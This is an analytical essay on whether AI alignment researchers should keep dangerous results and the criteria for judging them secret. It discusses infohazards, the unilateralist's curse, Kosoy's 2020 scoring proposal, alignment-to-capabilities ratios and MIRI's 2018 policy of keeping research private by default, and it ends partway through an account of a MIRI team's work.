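# Can a Model of AI Research Be Too Dangerous to Publish? The Problem of Secret Research Guidelines

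## The problem: judging dangerous research may take dangerous knowledge

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think some of their field's results should stay unpublished, because other people could use them to build dangerous AI systems sooner. Withholding only those results requires a way to tell them from harmless ones, and written research guidelines are the obvious choice. But to say which results are dangerous, the people writing the guidelines need some understanding of what AI research still lacks, and that understanding may be very useful to the people they want to keep the results from.

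Suppose a researcher at a small institute is trying to make AI systems follow instructions reliably over long tasks. She finds a training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power, and she asks a senior colleague whether she may publish it. The colleague has spent years on a private list of the obstacles between present systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. If the cost of training is on the list, her method brings AGI nearer. If the real obstacle is something else, such as that systems stop learning once their training ends, the method saves some companies money but does little to bring AGI nearer.

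So the answer depends on the list. The list would also give a company set on building AGI a research plan, so the colleague advises against publication but doesn't say why. The researcher cannot check the reasoning or point out that an item is out of date, and she will have to ask again about her next result. She has also learned from the refusal that the cost of training probably matters.

The colleague's list is a simple model of AI research. It describes what the field still lacks, how progress happens and how much a given result adds. "Model" here means a description of this kind, not a trained system. The missing pieces on such a list are its "ingredients."

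### Infohazards and exfohazards

The term "information hazard," often shortened to "infohazard," comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In ordinary use, the term now means the information itself.

Bostrom lists many types of information hazard, but only a few bear on AI research. A data hazard is a specific piece of dangerous information, such as the genome of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a capable team needs, and sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent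 idea that is already public. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm can't explore every possible route, so pointing out the few promising ones saves them a lot of effort. Defenders do this unintentionally, and the better they identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

In the invented case, the code for the training method is a data hazard, and the news that a threefold saving is possible is an idea hazard. The colleague's list is mostly an attention hazard. Every item on it may have appeared in open papers, but the list would help a rival by picking those items out from thousands of other suggestions.

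Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Bostrom's use of the word. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, he wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox does the reader no harm, but everyone is worse off if many people have it. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind of information, and LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page lists later posts with "exfohazard" or "exfohazardous" in their titles. The broad sense of "infohazard" is still used. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* (2020) had already called the narrow reading a misunderstanding of Bostrom, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines information hazards as information that may be harmful to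 share.

The dispute is partly about word choice, but it also shows that secrecy doesn't always serve the person kept from the information. A reader is glad to be spared a spoiler, whereas a researcher refused an exfohazard would usually benefit from having it and has only the holder's word that it would harm everyone else. Below, "infohazard" has its broad sense and mostly refers to information that speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

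### Why alignment researchers face the question

Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and capabilities research is about making them able to do more. Alignment work is not always safe to publish. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts that Paul Christiano began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s as an alignment technique, and that it later played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT. It made the chatbot polite enough for a mass public, and the product's success helped set off a race for stronger systems. Nielsen concludes that alignment work in general hastens the arrival of such systems.

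Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, agrees with much of the diagnosis but draws a milder conclusion. A system that doesn't do what its user wants is of little use, so alignment is itself a kind of capability, and any alignment technique with direct applications will find commercial users. Steiner thinks researchers have to accept some of this. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* similarly argues that most alignment techniques both bring AGI closer and improve the odds that it goes well, so it makes sense to ask how much a technique does of each.

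A single paper can make a difference even in a large field. Steiner gave the example of research on robustness, which concerns how systems cope with unusual inputs. A leading machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 deep-learning papers on the subject, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that output. Unlike most of their colleagues, alignment researchers also choose their questions with AGI in mind, and Steiner guessed that this reduced the effective size of the field to about ten papers. That guess dates from 2023 and the field has grown since, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figure.

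Steiner also compares research to the "tech tree" of a strategy game, in which each discovery unlocks others. On this view, whether a result does good or harm depends on what it unlocks, who is waiting to use it, and what they will reach first. The colleague in the example therefore could not answer without the list.

### One person deciding alone

The researcher could have skipped the conversation and trusted her own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this goes wrong. Suppose that several people hold the same result and any one of them can publish it. Each estimates, with some honest error, whether publication would do more good than harm, and acts on that estimate. The result comes out if the most optimistic person favours publication, so the group publishes too often even though nobody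 in it is selfish or biased.

If publication would in fact do harm, and each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person has a 10% chance of making the mistake (*p* = 10%), the chance that at least one does is 41% among five people and 65% among ten. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the harm is as large as the typical error in an estimate (one standard deviation), so *p* is about 16%, and four people bring the risk to roughly 50%. The formula assumes that people err independently. Researchers who read the same papers and share the same picture of the field tend to be wrong together, so the true risk is lower, though normally still above *p*.

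One remedy is for people to demand a larger expected benefit before they act. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two people and one standard deviation for four. They can also take a vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias, because only one estimate then counts. Giving every member a veto only reverses the bias, because the most pessimistic member then suppresses too much.

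The most natural remedy is to pool information and discuss the matter, but this is especially difficult with infohazards because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, sharing the information may be the act in dispute. The researcher can't consult ten colleagues about her method without revealing it to them. Shared guidelines would let her judge the case without revealing the method, which is a large part of their appeal.

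Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection from history. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them, and much progress has come from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* sides with the objection. A digest of writing on infohazards by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on humanity's long-term future, includes a further reason for caution about publishing, which is that it is much easier to release a secret later than to take back a disclosure.

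### The argument in steps

The following case for secret guidelines comes from a few lines that the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) wrote in the discussion below *Needed*, a post calling for an AI infohazard policy.

1. Guidelines on what to publish need criteria, that is, a statement of which results are dangerous and why.
2. Good criteria need a model of AI research, because the danger of a result depends on how far it supplies something the field lacks.
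3. The model may itself be an infohazard, because it picks out the ingredients most worth pursuing.
4. The people who hold the model therefore keep it secret, together with any guidelines that rest on it.
5. Outsiders then cannot widely check or correct the guidelines, and other organisations cannot adopt them.

One objection is that an institute could do without written criteria and rely on a procedure that sets who decides, who hears about the result, and how the decision is reviewed. One commenter on Kosoy's post argued that new results are by nature ones nobody has classified in advance, so judging each case on its details (the "inside view") would work better than any rule. The commenter said a researcher in doubt should talk to a few senior people. That may work tolerably well within one institute, but the senior people would still rely on a model in their heads, which is even harder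 to check than a secret written one.

Alternatively, the criteria might be too simple to need much of a model, which would make step 2 false. Nonlinear's digest describes a test of this kind, based first on how potent the information is (how large an effect it could have) and then on how rare it is (whether others already have it or soon will). A reviewer can apply this test roughly without detailed dangerous knowledge. But in AI, judging either potency or rarity requires a forecast of where research is going, and such forecasts are of doubtful quality. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which describes a scheme for official review of high-risk results before publication, concedes that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect what systems can do. The argument is strongest where somebody has a model that predicts well, because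 a poor one would be of little help to either a company building AGI or a reviewer.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the model may be hazardous. The leading AI companies have their own views on what to try next, and a small institute's list might add nothing to them. Steiner expects hoarded secrets to lose their value quickly. But Bostrom's attention hazard doesn't require new information, since drawing attention to a known idea can be dangerous. Much depends on how specific the model is. A reasoned case that one neglected method would give AI systems better memory is more likely to be hazardous than the common remark that they need it.

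A hazardous model need not be kept completely secret. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiers of disclosure for models of AI risk, with broad insights shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters reserved for trusted technical bodies. They suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, and that the numbers may be more sensitive. This scheme suits a model of AI research less well, because the structure is the list of ingredients, which a rival would want far more than the probabilities beside each item. An institute can more easily publish the procedure.

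Finally, an intermediary trusted by both sides could examine secret guidelines and report on them without revealing them. Someone should do this because people who hold a secret are poor judges of whether it is necessary. "Secrecy breeds corruption," Bostrom writes, after quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials who draw their status from access to classified material. In AI, the motive for secrecy can be commercial. Ezell and Bucknall observe in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI firms often control how people produce and share information about the risks of their systems, and may have incentives to conceal or distort it. An outsider who sees only that a firm refused to disclose information cannot tell whether the information is dangerous or just embarrassing to the firm.

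### What exactly is secret

People who discuss secrecy in research often fail to distinguish between three things an organisation might hide: a result, the criteria it uses to judge results, and the existence of those criteria.

If an institute hides a result but publishes its criteria, outsiders can dispute the criteria, propose better ones or adopt them, although they cannot see whether the institute applied them properly. If the criteria are secret too, outsiders can ask for a review only if they know the criteria exist. They can also try to infer the criteria from the institute's decisions, as the researcher did from her colleague's refusal.

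There is a serious reason to hide even the existence of secret criteria. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. A published notice that certain criteria are secret is therefore a small attention hazard. But without a notice, outsiders cannot correct mistakes in criteria they have never heard of.

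The nine cases below come from AI, cryptography, nuclear physics and biology. In each, people had to decide whether to publish their reasons for calling some knowledge dangerous, show them to a chosen few, or hide them. All nine cases left a public record, so the selection misses any organisation that has kept the existence of its criteria secret.

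## Kosoy's 2020 proposal for scoring AI results

*Needed: AI infohazard policy*, which Kosoy posted in September 2020, consists mostly of questions. She thought it unreasonable to expect every alignment researcher to decide alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest, since this takes technical knowledge of AI and some knowledge of how progress happens, perhaps from the historical record. Organisations worried about AI risk might have internal policies, but as far as she knew they neither shared nor discussed them. (The alignment company Conjecture later published its own.) Even if the policies were individually reasonable, the organisations could end up in a bad Nash equilibrium, where everyone does badly and nobody can improve matters by changing course alone. She therefore wanted alignment researchers to debate the subject publicly until they reached a consensus, or at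 least a range of reasonable policies.

The policy would have to cover the criteria for publication, whom researchers could ask for advice, and how to handle a result that looks dangerous. This last part would include whether the discoverer should share the result with a narrow circle, who should be in that circle, and whether to run experiments in secret. Kosoy also expected several tiers of precautions for testing new algorithms, such as limiting the data or computing power, with the tier chosen based on an estimate of the algorithm's potential. Researchers should usually not begin work they would have to hide, but sometimes the implications only become clear later. Some results might also deserve publication even though they bring AGI closer, because they make a good outcome more likely.

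How much to publish also depends on how close researchers are to safe AGI. In what Kosoy calls the midgame, no group is likely to reach safe AGI by itself, so researchers depend on each other's work and should publish most of their results. In the endgame, a single group might manage it, and the incentives for secrecy grow stronger. One commenter replied that the claim about the midgame looked much more doubtful without the word "safe," given GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had presented a few months earlier. A group that cannot build safe AGI may still be able to build unsafe AGI. A group also needs some idea of what is still missing to tell the midgame from the endgame.

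### Three scales and a list of ingredients

Kosoy sketched her scoring idea in the comments, replying to someone who doubted that anyone could write a useful policy in advance. Researchers would keep updating a model of the ingredients still missing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They would then use a rule of thumb to judge how dangerous a result is, based on how much progress it makes on each ingredient and how concrete and original it is.

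Suppose the invented institute's list has two ingredients, much cheaper training and learning that continues after training ends. The researcher's method cuts the cost of training to a third, but her senior colleague thinks the cost must fall a hundredfold. Someone else at the institute has made a small network learn new facts without losing earlier ones, using an idea from immunology, where the body learns to fight new infections without forgetting old ones. This second method is far too slow for a large network, and nobody knows whether a faster version would solve the whole problem.

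| Scale | Levels, from least to most dangerous | Cheaper training | Immunology method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on the ingredient | relevant but clearly insufficient; may or may not be sufficient; plausibly a full solution | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Concreteness | abstract idea; impractical method; practical method | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Originality | synthesis of ideas in the field; improvement on an idea in the field; application of an idea from outside it; completely out of the blue | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

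Originality matters because other people will soon find an obvious result, so withholding it gains little time. Originality corresponds to rarity in the test from Nonlinear's digest, while progress and concreteness together resemble potency.

Each ingredient can receive 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible scores. Kosoy did not say how to weigh the scales against one another, so reviewers could disagree about which of the two invented results to hold back. The immunology method scores higher on progress and originality, and the training method scores higher on concreteness. A reviewer who fears next year's products would hold back the training method, while one who fears a breakthrough would hold back the immunology method. Of the 630 possible pairs of different scores, 324 have one score at least as high as the other on all three scales. Reviewers need a further rule to rank the remaining 306.

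The scales also don't account for how many other ingredients are missing. Solving one ingredient fully changes little if nine others are still missing, but it may be decisive if that ingredient is the last.

### What could be public

Kosoy herself objected that the model might be an infohazard, in which case the guidelines would have to be secret too. She added that a new result might have major implications for the model. Suppose the immunology method shows that a system that keeps learning never needs retraining from scratch. Then the cost of training matters less than the institute thought, and the researcher's method deserves a lower score than it got. Completely unexpected results are especially difficult because they score highest for originality and are also the most likely to supply an ingredient that nobody had listed.

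Her objection applies less to the three scales than to the list. The scales are general enough to be harmless, and she published them in her comment. A researcher who has never seen the list can judge how concrete her result is and, if she knows the literature, how original. Those two scores give one of twelve combinations, and she needs the list only for the progress score. An institute could therefore publish the scales, ask researchers to score their own work on concreteness and originality, and have a reviewer with access to the list score progress.

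But the reviewer's verdicts can give the list away. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that learning after training is on the list. She believes that the institute holds back half of all results on listed ingredients, and 5% of other results for unrelated reasons. If she hears that it has held back a result on this subject, the odds rise tenfold, from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, which is a probability of 71%. A second refusal brings it to 96%. Approvals are informative too, and three of them without a refusal would bring the original 20% down to about 4%. (The calculation assumes that, for a given list, the verdicts are independent.)

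This can happen even if the institute doesn't announce its refusals. Each researcher knows the decision on her own work, and colleagues notice when someone stops publishing on a subject. A rival could even submit pairs of results that are equally concrete and original and differ only in the ingredient they address. The public scales would make such pairs easier to design.

One defence is to hold back some harmless results as well. If the institute refuses 25% of results on unlisted subjects instead of 5%, a refusal only doubles the odds, and the outsider's estimate rises to 33% after one refusal and 50% after two. However, five times as many harmless results then stay unpublished.

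### The replies

Replying to the commenter who preferred case-by-case judgement to any rule, Kosoy agreed that nothing replaces the inside view, but still thought guidelines could direct people's attention to the right considerations. The scales can serve as a checklist for this purpose. If two reviewers have both seen the list and disagree about the immunology method, they can find out whether they disagree about its practicality or about how much of the problem it solves.

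The same commenter thought that people overrate the danger of publishing intermediate results that could lead to something dangerous, because even simple further steps are hard to find for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers took a long time to get from the earliest papers on neural networks to backpropagation, the standard method for training them. The commenter had recently worked on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, and thought that the right three sentences from a time traveller would have saved months. This is a good argument for publishing most intermediate results, but it is also an argument for hiding the ingredient list, because a good list might contain hints that save other researchers months.

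The commenter's advice to consult a few senior people reduces the unilateralist's curse but doesn't remove it. Suppose that fifty researchers at five institutes have all found the same harmful result, and that each has an independent 10% chance of thinking it safe. If they decide alone, the chance that somebody publishes is 99.5%. If each institute decides as a body with the same 10% error rate, the chance falls to 41%, and if discussion halves the error rate, it falls to 23%. The institute with the laxest standards now determines the outcome, as the commenter acknowledged, and institutes have a reason to become defensive about sharing anything, including work that others need for safety. Another commenter on Kosoy's post suggested a public page naming trusted people who had offered to give feedback in confidence. A researcher could then get advice from outside her own institute, though she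 would still have to take the adviser's model on trust.

Several people discussed publishing a result without drawing attention to it. The commenter who favoured the inside view said that information about nuclear weapons tends to be either secret or well known among those interested, whereas AI has many papers in between that are public but hardly ever cited. A researcher could publish a mildly worrying result in an obscure paper, perhaps under a pseudonym, and still let others build on it. Someone else pointed to OpenAI's phased release of GPT-2, an earlier language model, as another option between secrecy and full publication.

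Others in the thread doubted that obscurity would bring much benefit or last long. One suspected that most citations of such papers come from people who already know the author, so publishing does little to attract collaborators and private ways of finding feedback and partners would work better. Another warned that a new method for comparing writing styles could suddenly expose many pseudonyms. Obscurity also protects a paper much less from people searching for a particular ingredient than from people browsing. This matters for Kosoy's scheme because anyone who obtained the list could search for every item on it. In 2020, papers also had some protection because nobody could read all the papers from a large AI conference before the next one, but a rival can now have AI systems read them.

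The sharpest disagreement was over who should take part. A commenter argued that people who work under guidelines should help write them, because guidelines imposed from outside make them defensive. The commenter thought it unwise for alignment researchers to decide what to withhold without consulting the wider AI research community. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for other alignment researchers who might be interested. She said the wider community did not share her assumptions about risk, and she believed that most of its work was actively harmful. She was less worried about the general public than about AI researchers, who were the people she wanted to withhold things from.

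Her answer is consistent, but it makes errors in the list harder to correct. She would keep the list from people who build AI systems every day, who are well placed to notice obsolete items or missing obstacles. Alignment researchers could still correct one another, except where they make the same mistakes.

Kosoy had no means of enforcing the guidelines and meant them to be voluntary. She suggested a pledge to follow them could earn a researcher some trust, and that people might share unpublished knowledge with those who proved trustworthy enough. An institute could share its ingredient list in the same way, which would allow some debate about the list and give a rival a reason to make the pledge.

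*Total research transparency would be nice* describes nearly the opposite arrangement. Anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and system designs, and could run the same experiments. People who disliked a line of work would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. The post argues that this would make rules radically simpler to work out and enforce. It would certainly remove the problem of debating a secret list. But everyone would have a dangerous result before anyone could agree to ban its use, so the arrangement depends on effective bans. Kosoy was writing for people who had no power to impose them.

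### Comparing alignment with capabilities

In a 2020 comment, Kosoy proposed a rule that seems to need no list of ingredients. Suppose research adds to two totals, alignment and capabilities. AGI arrives when capabilities reach a threshold, and it goes well if alignment has reached its own threshold by then. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and a single paper adds little to either total. Under these assumptions, a researcher should publish if the ratio of alignment to capabilities in her result is higher than the ratio for all future research combined.

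An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the rest of the world adds 2 units of alignment and 10 units of capabilities a year, a ratio of 0.2, and AGI is 100 units of capabilities away. The world will have added 20 units of alignment by the time AGI arrives. If a researcher publishes a paper worth 1 unit of alignment and 2 of capabilities, the rest of the world needs to add only 98 units of capabilities and adds 19.6 units of alignment in that time, for a total of 20.6. AGI arrives about ten weeks sooner but is more likely to go well. Kosoy had this kind of result in mind when she wrote that some work deserves publication even if it brings AGI closer. If the paper had contained the same 2 units of capabilities but only 0.2 units of alignment, the total would have been 19.8, and the researcher should not have published it.

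In general, a paper with *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities changes the final amount of alignment by *a* − *Rc*, where *R* is the rest of the world's ratio of alignment to capabilities. The change is positive when *a*/*c* is greater than *R*. A paper with exactly the world's ratio changes only the date. The effect on the chance of success depends on the uncertainty about the alignment threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 40 units away, the extra 0.6 units raise the chance of success from 50% to 51.5%. The commenter also counted research on better chips as capabilities research, which lowers *R* and makes the test easier to pass because such work adds almost no alignment.

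Kosoy accepted the rule for a single result when the output of the rest of the world is known, but gave two counterexamples. In one, a researcher produces a result every year, usually worth 1 unit of alignment and 1 of capabilities. She and the rest of the world together usually add 3 units of alignment and 11 of capabilities a year. One year, her result is worth 0.5 units of alignment and 2 of capabilities. Its ratio of 0.25 is higher than the outside world's 0.2, so by the rule she should publish. But the 2 units of capabilities bring AGI forward by 2/11 of a year, and in that time she and everyone else would have added about 0.55 units of alignment, which is more than the 0.5 she gains by publishing. She could include her own research in the comparison, but then the decision depends on what she will publish later, which depends on the same rule. Kosoy called this self-reference somewhat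 confusing.

The other counterexample involves luck. Kosoy supposed that the world's research follows a random walk, so progress may turn out better or worse than its average direction. Say that alignment must reach 25 units before capabilities reach 100, and that the expected alignment total by then is only 20, with a standard deviation of 5. Under a normal distribution, the chance of success is 16%. An unusually large result worth 4 units of alignment and 19 of capabilities has a ratio of 0.21, so it passes the test, and it raises the expected total to 20.2. But only 81 units of capabilities progress remain unpredictable, so the standard deviation shrinks to 4.5 and the chance of success falls to 14%. When the average direction leads to failure, success depends on a lucky deviation, and a large result in roughly that direction leaves less research in which one could occur.

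Both counterexamples start with known numbers, but estimating those numbers requires much of the hidden model. Suppose the researcher's cheaper training method is worth 0.5 units of alignment. If the cost of training is a real obstacle to AGI, the method may be worth 5 units of capabilities, a ratio of 0.1, and she should withhold it. If the real obstacle is something else, it may be worth 1 unit, a ratio of 0.5, and she should publish. To choose between these figures, she needs to know whether the cost of training is a real obstacle. She also needs to know what alignment research lacks and to forecast everyone else's work.

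*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* sets out a similar ratio and concedes that hard numbers for it are "essentially impossible to conjure." It adds that people's intuitions about important ideas are rarely honest, let alone correct. The post suggests that sharing work openly may not be safe if a good outcome depends on one of these nearly unknowable quantities being favourable. Even a careful analysis by one person is not evidence that sharing the work is safe.

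Many decisions don't need precise numbers, however. With the world's ratio at 0.2, a paper worth 1 unit of alignment passes whether it adds 0.5 units of capabilities or 3. A faster chip with no use in alignment fails under almost any assumptions about the field. In such cases a researcher can use the ratio without a detailed list, which is an advantage over Kosoy's scales. The researcher needs the detail when a result's ratio is close to the world's or when its effect on capabilities is very uncertain.

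Treating capabilities as a single total also assumes that the contributions of different advances can be added together. That may be false if AGI requires every ingredient on a list. The immunology method might be worth very little while nine other ingredients are missing and a great deal once researchers have found them, so somebody has to keep the list up to date to know what the method is worth. An institute also couldn't safely publish its estimates in place of the list. If it scored a paper on memory at 5 units of capabilities and an equally practical paper on training costs at 1, readers could see which obstacle it took more seriously.

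## MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default

An institute can avoid scoring each result for danger if it keeps all results private until someone makes a case for release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted this rule in 2018, two years before Kosoy's proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that it would also be more moral than humans. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

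Nate Soares announced the policy as MIRI's executive director in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). MIRI would keep most results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent organisation in the field to stop publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data" on the consequences.

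The policy applied mainly to a line of research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers in many small steps. The finished system is hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation, designed from the start to be transparent and easier to align. Soares described this aim and said that the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, but he withheld the technical details.

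### Soares's reasons

Several of Soares's reasons for privacy would hold even if infohazards did not exist. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from them. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, hundreds of pages that most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Researchers also spend less effort on how their work will look when they know nobody is watching. Given these other reasons, MIRI's privacy was weak evidence that it had found anything dangerous.

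Soares explained the danger with two analogies. The first is interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1, for instance, its square root lies between 1.37 and 1.45. The method guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should share them as widely as possible, because capabilities researchers could use them to make their systems safer without gaining any extra power.

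The second analogy is to probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. An insight into alignment might likewise open a new line of capabilities research years later. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance whether one of MIRI's insights would do this, and concluded that MIRI should be cautious and perhaps wait a very long time before releasing anything.

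The analogies show that both kinds of insight exist, but not how common each is. Soares also conceded that the second kind matters less if AGI is near, because a basic insight would have little time to influence capabilities. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. So the case for secrecy depended on a model of AI research, specifically on whether AGI still needed new basic ideas or mostly more of what researchers were already doing.

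Soares did not set out such a model. He wrote that he was conveying "what I believe, but not necessarily why," and that he was not offering an argument that would persuade any rational person in his position. Readers could check whether his reasons were consistent, but they could not test his judgement that the research might be dangerous.

His remaining reason was that many of the researchers shied away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everybody understood that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process, and researchers reported that they thought more freely there. Under the new policy they could share an idea with colleagues first and ask whether it was dangerous only before releasing it more widely.

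This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from people at MIRI, including Soares, and feeling freer need not lead to better research. The earlier practice seems to have been burdensome. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before publishing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and by her account it involved no practical engineering.

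### Deciding later

Default privacy lets MIRI withhold a result without first setting criteria or showing that the result is dangerous. If the danger is unclear, the result stays private until the institute understands it better. MIRI could also choose its audience later, and might show a finding to another closed research group without publishing it. Soares admitted that waiting had drawbacks. The later a result comes out, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely it is that somebody has already duplicated the work.

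Somebody still has to judge whether a result's benefit to safety outweighs its danger before releasing it, and this takes the same knowledge as deciding to withhold it. A LessWrong commenter who defended the policy suggested that if everyone working on a research programme thinks it should obviously be public, it should be made public without further bureaucracy. This protects against a single optimist, but not against a mistake that the whole team shares. The same commenter warned that the incentives in machine learning favour publication and lead many people to call work obviously safe when the evidence doesn't warrant it.

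Default privacy also reveals less than selective refusals, which could expose the items on an ingredient list. Suppose an institute withholds 98% of its results on subjects it considers dangerous and 90% of the rest. An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance that a subject is on the dangerous list, and learns that the institute has withheld a result on it, should raise that estimate only to 21%. A release is more informative and should lower the estimate to 5%. But to conceal the list this way, the institute has to withhold nine out of ten harmless results.

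Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, which he gave as the reason MIRI hadn't adopted it years before. He thought MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get scientific feedback from outside, and raise money from donors, who could see less of its work. Other researchers would progress more slowly without its insights, and secrecy would bring social difficulties and extra administration.

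Readers raised other drawbacks in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Rob Bensinger's post linking to the announcement. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers learn the field from MIRI's published work, often years before they could apply for a job there. A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on related questions and feared rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for a group that needed to concentrate, but "a very bad strategy" for building a field of alignment research.

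John Maxwell's comment addressed errors more directly. He cited a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately, because all three are unlikely to make the same mistake. Alignment teams that worked independently might likewise avoid sharing a fatal flaw. But NASA then compares the three programs' answers. An institute that keeps its research private also works independently, but its results can't be compared this way unless it eventually shows them to someone.

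### Secrecy between colleagues

The policy was supposed to let researchers speak freely inside MIRI. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described a less open institute in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), though her account concerns the period before the announcement. She wrote that MIRI "became very secretive about research" as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, and that many colleagues had secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She had already criticised secret reasons for expecting AGI soon in a 2019 essay.

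Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to admit to having a secret project. Instead, they were to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. Taylor was also discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about timelines in MIRI's wider community would bring AI sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous the forecasts were.

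In the discussion of her account, one commenter thought it made little sense to keep secrets from colleagues who already understood the dangers, because they need to be as productive as possible and having to ask an authority for permission to talk slows them down.

Others replied that secrecy between trusted colleagues is normal in military and intelligence organisations, and that information security relies on the same principle. Each person gets only the information that they need for their work. This isn't an accusation of disloyalty, since even a reliable person sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a 2% chance of letting it slip in a given year. If twenty people know it, the chance of a leak is 33%, and if four know it, 8%. But the same restriction makes errors harder to find. If each person who sees a project has a 10% chance of noticing its fatal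 flaw, twenty people find the flaw with a probability of 88% and four with a probability of only 34%. (The numbers are invented, and both calculations assume that people act independently.)

Another defence was that it makes sense for a group to have rules in place early, because it may be too late to introduce them once the group knows it has a dangerous secret. One commenter had gathered that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory.

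She also objected that the ban on questions hid only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help an outsider build AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. This is a strong argument against the ban, though it doesn't weaken the case for hiding the projects' contents. The arrangement also placed a heavy burden on the executive. Twenty researchers form 190 pairs, and the executive would have to notice a useful connection in any of them without help from the two people who knew the work best.

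### When the hazard is a way of thinking

It is easier to restrict access to a secret with clear boundaries, such as a blueprint, than to a way of thinking. Thomas Kwa worked from September 2022 to September 2023 on a small MIRI team where the feared infohazard was a way of thinking. He described this work in a LessWrong dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). He and his teammates, including Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, ended up studying idealised forms of goal-directed thought. Soares mentored the team part-time, talking with them for about four hours a day, one week in six.

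According to Kwa, the fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that was good for both alignment and capabilities research. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, those researchers might pick up the mindset and pass it on to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Soares also withheld most of his detailed models from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. Kwa's understanding was that Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk.

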